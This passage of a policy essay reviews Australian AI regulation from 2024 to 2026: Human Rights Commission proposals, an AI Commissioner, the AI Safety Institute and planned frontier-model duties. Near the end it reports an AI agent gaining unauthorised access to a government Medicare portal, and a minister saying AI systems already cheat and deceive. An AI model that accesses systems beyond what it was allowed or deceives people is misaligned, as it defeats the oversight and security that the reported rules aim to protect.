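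This is a serious problem for any general AI law. The Human Rights Commission could reply that rights provide some common objectives, such as avoiding discrimination, and that regulators could add guidance for each sector. The Commission's proposed list would also help if each item explained the harm companies should test for, as the entry on employment decisions did.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also argued that AI rules can distract from bad decisions by people. Its example was Robodebt, an unlawful government scheme that used automated income matching to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The scheme sent over 700,000 notices, of which 470,000 were later found to be wrong. The think tank blamed poor policy and supervision more than the software. The Commission had used Robodebt in 2023 to show the danger of automated decisions made without human scrutiny or clear reasons.

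Both accounts are partly right. The method of calculating debts would have been unlawful even if officials had applied it by hand, but automation allowed the government to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. In 2021, Farthing and colleagues proposed a more direct safeguard, which would require agencies to assess whether legislation authorised an AI system before using it to make administrative decisions. The Commission did not repeat this proposal in 2024, although it would have answered the think tank's objection better than an AI Act alone.

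### The support for Option 3

The consumer group CHOICE made a fuller case for a single Act than the Commission did. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), CHOICE argued that separate reforms would protect people in some markets before others, and that new kinds of business might not be covered by any sector's rules. It also argued that later governments could update one Act more easily. CHOICE also wanted reforms to privacy and consumer law, and said that Parliament should design the Act to avoid duplication.

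CHOICE also preferred Option 3 to Option 2. Australia's existing framework law, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, provides standard enforcement powers for other Acts to adopt. CHOICE said this law brought consistency to existing powers, whereas AI requires new duties and new ways to enforce them. It thought laws such as the Therapeutic Goods Act and the Gene Technology Act were better comparisons. These comparisons help show that special laws for risky products or technologies are not unusual in Australia. But high-risk AI is harder to identify than medicines or genetically modified organisms, so the drafting problem remains.

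The submission's survey evidence is less useful for choosing between the options. In early 2024, CHOICE surveyed 1,058 households and found that 77% of people wanted the government to make businesses assess the risks of AI products before release. This is good evidence of support for such checks, but the guardrails would have required them under any of the three options.

The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet users, also supported Option 3. ACCAN's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) describes the Act as a default baseline, with extra rules for particular sectors where needed. This is a useful reply to the OAIC and the Center for Data Innovation, because a common minimum does not prevent specialised regulators from setting more precise requirements. The Commission's position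 was compatible with ACCAN's, but the Commission explained less clearly how general and specific rules would relate.

The think tank Per Capita wanted a new AI Act, with an AI Commissioner to oversee AI across the whole economy. Its main concern was certainty, and its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) recommends separate lists of high-risk, medium-risk and low-risk activities. Parliament could put such lists in a framework law too, so they are not a reason to prefer Option 3. Per Capita also asked how the rules would apply to AI products that were already on the market and frequently updated. The Commission did not address this, though many of the systems it was worried about were already in use.

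The Australian Academy of Science supported Option 3, as did consumer groups and think tanks. Its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommends a new Act for the whole economy. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, had no preference. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), the Bank asked for more detail on how each option would work and affect existing rules.

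### The EU and Canadian models

The Commission cited two overseas laws, the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in support of its first recommendation. Both were broad AI laws of the kind it wanted, but it did not use them to argue for Option 3.

Canada's proposal never became law. It was part of Bill C-27, which lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, three months after the Commission's submission.

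The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The bans on unacceptable uses have applied since February 2025, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026. The duties most like Australia's guardrails cover high-risk systems such as hiring tools. They were also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for hiring and other listed uses.

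The EU therefore remains a model for an Australian Act, but there is little experience of how its high-risk rules work in practice. Australia could also align with the EU without Option 3, since a framework law could use the EU's definitions. When Finlay argued for an AI Act in August 2025, she cited new AI laws in Colorado and Texas, neither of which had yet taken effect, and did not mention the EU or Canada.

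## The AI Commissioner, the call for deadlines and the government's response

Under Option 3, an independent regulator would monitor and enforce the new AI Act. In recommendation 8, the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed this idea but thought the role was too narrow. It wanted an AI Commissioner, an independent statutory office that would also advise, educate and help existing regulators. Its first reason was that businesses, agencies and the public were adopting AI rapidly, often without understanding the risks or the rules that might soon apply to them.

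The submission covers the office in four short paragraphs. For the design, it refers readers to the 2021 Final Report.

### The office designed in 2021

Recommendation 22 of the 2021 report gives the AI Safety Commissioner, as the Commission then called the office, four functions:

- work with regulators to build their technical skills in the areas they already regulate
- monitor and investigate trends in the use of AI, especially where human rights are at risk
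- give policy makers independent expertise on AI and human rights
- issue guidance to government and companies on complying with the law and ethical requirements

The AI Commissioner's main purpose would be to help regulators understand AI. The Australian Human Rights Commission used bank lending as an example. Banks have always assessed whether customers can repay a loan, but they increasingly use AI to do it, and a financial regulator must apply its existing rules to a process its staff may not understand. The Commissioner would teach the regulator's staff how lenders use AI and where problems are most likely to arise. The regulator would still decide whether a bank had broken the law.

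Elsewhere in the 2021 report, the Commission suggested more work for the office, such as auditing every current or proposed use of AI in federal agencies' decisions and developing a tool to help companies assess their effects on human rights.

Under Recommendation 23, the office would be independent of government in its structure, operations and legal mandate. The government would provide all or most of its funding, though the Commission was open to some income from industry or the community if there were protections against conflicts of interest. The office would also have to consider the effects of AI on vulnerable and marginalised people, and convene an advisory council of senior officials from bodies such as the competition regulator and the national science agency.

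The Commission did not mind whether the office was a new body or part of an existing one, and gave an example of each. The eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online harm, has a separate office but relies on staff from the communications regulator. The National Children's Commissioner works inside the Human Rights Commission. The Commission left the choice to a public consultation, which was sensible because the Commission was a possible host and so had an interest in the result.

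Some people consulted in 2021 wanted the office to promote innovation as well as rights. The Commission decided against this because many companies already had a commercial interest in promoting AI, while far fewer bodies focused on protecting people from it. This is a good reason to give an adviser a narrow focus, but it is less convincing for a regulator that can penalise companies, because such a regulator would normally have to consider what its decisions cost them.

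### The addition of enforcement

Recommendations 22 and 23 give the proposed office no enforcement functions. The 2021 report has a passage headed "No need for a dedicated regulator of AI", in keeping with its general opposition to AI-specific law. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties had suggested that the office should audit algorithms for bias and be able to impose fines or bans. The Commission agreed that the office should have powers to investigate and audit, but expected it to use them sparingly and did not recommend fines or bans.

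In 2024, the Commission said an AI Commissioner could have an "expansive role" in law reform, enforcement and community engagement. Yet it recommended the office "as proposed" in 2021, which would not have had the power to enforce an AI Act. The Commission did not acknowledge that the role had changed. It also gave much more weight to public education, which in 2021 was only something the office might take on "in time".

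The Commission probably meant to add the advisory functions proposed in 2021 to the Department's proposed regulator. A regulator that investigates companies learns where they go wrong and can write better guidance. But an employer that suspects its hiring tool is biased may hesitate to seek help from a regulator that can also fine it. Other Australian regulators both advise and enforce, so the problem is manageable, but the law would need to set out how the regulator could use information that companies volunteer.

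### The OAIC's objection

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, opposed a new AI regulator, mainly because it expected duplication. The OAIC said that guardrail three alone involves privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure law. It doubted that one new body could work effectively across all these areas, and expected people to be confused about where to complain. It also thought the proposal was premature because many of the harms were still emerging, the gaps in existing laws were not yet well understood, and current regulators needed time to work out how their laws applied. The OAIC was willing to reconsider an AI regulator later.

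The OAIC also had an interest in the outcome. It described itself as "in many ways the default regulator of AI", and it would keep that position under Option 2. But the rejected job applicant illustrates its concern about complaints. She may already have to choose between a discrimination complaint to the Human Rights Commission, a claim under the Fair Work Act and a privacy complaint to the OAIC. An AI regulator would be one more place to complain, unless its job included directing her to the right one.

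The Human Rights Commission did not address these objections, but it could have answered some of them from its 2021 report. That report quotes the OAIC in support of a central source of technical expertise for regulators. The OAIC had suggested the United Kingdom's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body, as a model. In 2024, the OAIC still wanted a strong way to coordinate regulators, and it mentioned a British forum of digital regulators that has its own chief executive and staff and offers innovators joint advice. The Commission and the OAIC therefore agreed on much of the purpose of the office proposed in 2021.

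The Commission could also say that a government finds the gaps in its laws by monitoring the use of AI, so it should create an office to look for them before they become clear.

These answers work for the advisory role proposed in 2021, but much less well for the enforcement role proposed in 2024. If a company trained a hiring tool on inaccurate personal information, both the OAIC and the AI Commissioner might investigate. The Commission should have proposed a rule for deciding which would take the lead.

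### Recommendation 7: a timetable

The Commission's seventh recommendation was that the government "must provide clear and accurate timelines" for AI regulation. It considered mandatory guardrails urgent whichever legal option the government chose. It welcomed the two rounds of consultation but said reform was too slow to keep pace with AI. It also complained that the government had not implemented most of the Commission's 2021 recommendations.

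The request for deadlines was reasonable but vague. The Commission suggested no dates and did not say which steps needed them, so a minister could satisfy recommendation 7 by announcing a date several years away. A government cannot promise when Parliament will pass a law, but it can promise to publish a draft bill or respond to a consultation by a certain day, and the Commission could have asked for both.

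### How the government dropped the guardrails

The Commission's position soon gained support in Parliament. On 26 November 2024, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had advised in May, recommended a dedicated law for the whole economy, in line with Option 3. Like the Commission, the committee wanted to define high-risk AI through principles and a non-exhaustive list. It also wanted the definition to include uses that affect people's rights at work. But a Senate committee cannot compel the government to legislate, and no bill followed.

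Husic, who had proposed the guardrails, left the ministry after the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. In an August interim report, the Productivity Commission recommended that the government pause work on mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. The recommendation was consistent with the Productivity Commission's own 2024 submission.

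In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, almost 14 months after the consultation closed, the government went further than pausing the guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators instead. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, which is part of the plan, justifies this on the grounds that regulators already enforce these laws and adapt them to new risks. Each regulator would therefore remain responsible for AI-related harms in its own field, with technical support from a new AI Safety Institute.

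The plan has some merit, because existing regulators know their industries and can act without waiting for a new Act. But it leaves open the gaps that the Department identified in 2024. Technical advice can help a regulator use its powers better, but it cannot extend them to a software company that the law doesn't cover.

### The AI Safety Institute as a partial substitute

*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by Ayres and Charlton, had announced the new body in November 2025, a week before the plan. Its job is to evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. It also gives regulators independent advice to help them ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, later reported that the Institute was in operation and was testing some of the most powerful models. In his speech,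 he said that AI systems were already cheating and deceiving in ways their creators had not intended, and that the time to deal with this was while it was still confined to the laboratory.

The Australian Human Rights Commission responded to the plan in its 2026 assessment of human rights in Australia. It observed that the government had moved away from mandatory guardrails and that AI-specific safeguards were mostly voluntary. It still wanted the guardrails, along with "adequately resourced oversight". It was also concerned that government agencies were using AI to make decisions without adequate legal safeguards, which it said undermined procedural fairness.

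The Commission still proposed an AI Commissioner. It conceded that the government might implement the proposal "to some extent" through the Institute, but did not specify the extent. The Institute has the 2021 design's function of helping regulators, and it shares the tasks of monitoring AI and advising ministers. These make up much of what the Commission originally asked for, and the government deserves some credit for them.

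The proposed AI Commissioner and the Institute differ mostly in their safeguards. The Commission wanted a statutory office, which a minister could not close or redirect without going to Parliament, whereas ministers created the Institute by announcement. The Commission also wanted the office to have powers to investigate or audit companies' AI, because a body without them depends on the companies' cooperation. The Commissioner would have focused mainly on human rights. The Institute's work on the capabilities of advanced models may uncover serious dangers, but it is unlikely to reveal that a recruitment company's software gives women lower scores.

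### The Office of AI and the Medicare breach

The government returned to legislation on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI framework in a speech at the University of Sydney. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would build on the government's existing expectations of data centres. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the standards would regulate data centres' energy use and require AI companies to compensate Australian creatives.

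A new Office of AI would draft the standards. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains that the Office would also bring together AI work from across government. This could provide some of the coordination the OAIC had wanted. But the Office is part of the prime minister's department, so it is not the independent office the Commission had in mind.

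The government had paid some attention to everyday uses of AI. In July, Ayres, Leigh and Charlton also published a list of AI safety priorities that included consumer law and automated decisions by government. Both were closer to the Commission's concerns than data centres were.

Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay replied to Albanese's speech the next day in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future* (Finlay, 2026). She called the framework "a welcome step" but said it lacked an express commitment to human rights. She asked who would be accountable when AI went wrong and whether people could understand and challenge decisions about them, and mentioned that AI can affect who gets a job interview. She did not call for an AI Act, mandatory guardrails or an AI Commissioner. An opinion piece has little room for detail, but it would have been a good time to repeat at least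 one specific request because the government was about to draft a law.

The next change followed a security incident in June 2026. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that OpenAI told the government roughly three months later, in an email to a general public inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the effect on government systems was minor but the access and the delay were unacceptable.

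A rapid review commissioned by the government made 18 recommendations. One was to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government accepted all 18. Accepting a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting or criminal penalties does not commit the government to introducing either.

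On 10 November, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies, those that develop the most advanced models. As So lists them, the companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models
3. notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
4. allow independent assessment of their models
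5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
6. adapt as technology and standards change

The regulator could impose significant penalties. White writes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work alongside the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation.

None of this is law yet, and the duties are to be part of the same bill as the rules on data centres and copyright. In July, Albanese expected to introduce that bill in early 2027, and *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) gave the same timing on 21 November. But *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date. More than two years after recommendation 7, the planned law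 is much narrower than the one the Commission recommended and has only an approximate date. The Commission does not appear to have published a response to the November plan.

### The November plan and the submission

The planned law has some features of Option 3. It would bind developers directly and have its own regulator, without waiting for amendments to older laws. Four of its six duties resemble the 2024 guardrails on accountability, risk management, security and independent assessment. Incident reporting is a useful addition because none of the ten guardrails would clearly have required OpenAI to tell the government promptly about the Medicare breach.

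The main difference is who must comply. The guardrails would have covered a bank, a hospital or an employer that used high-risk AI. The six duties are for a few companies that develop very advanced "frontier" models. The employer that rejected the software engineer would have no new obligations, and neither would its supplier, unless the supplier also developed frontier models. If the supplier had built its tool on an OpenAI model, the duties would apply to OpenAI but not to the supplier's decision to score CVs by how closely they resembled those of current staff.

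By regulating the most advanced models, the government has revived the part of the 2024 proposals that covered general-purpose AI. The Commission did not comment on that part.

The two proposals also concern different harms. The government wants to prevent AI systems from breaking into computers, escaping control or causing other major damage. These dangers were much less obvious in October 2024, and the Commission's proposals would have done little to address them. The Commission was worried about discrimination, surveillance and unexplained decisions, which can harm many people without any security failure. The duty to reduce "major risks" might cover discrimination by a widely used model, depending on how the government drafts it, but ministers have so far presented the duties as safety and security measures.

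An affected person would gain very little. Under the six duties, companies would report and pay penalties to the government. The plan has no equivalent of guardrail six, which would have required companies to tell the applicant that AI had informed the decision about her, or of guardrail seven, which would have given her a way to challenge it. She would still have to rely on existing law.
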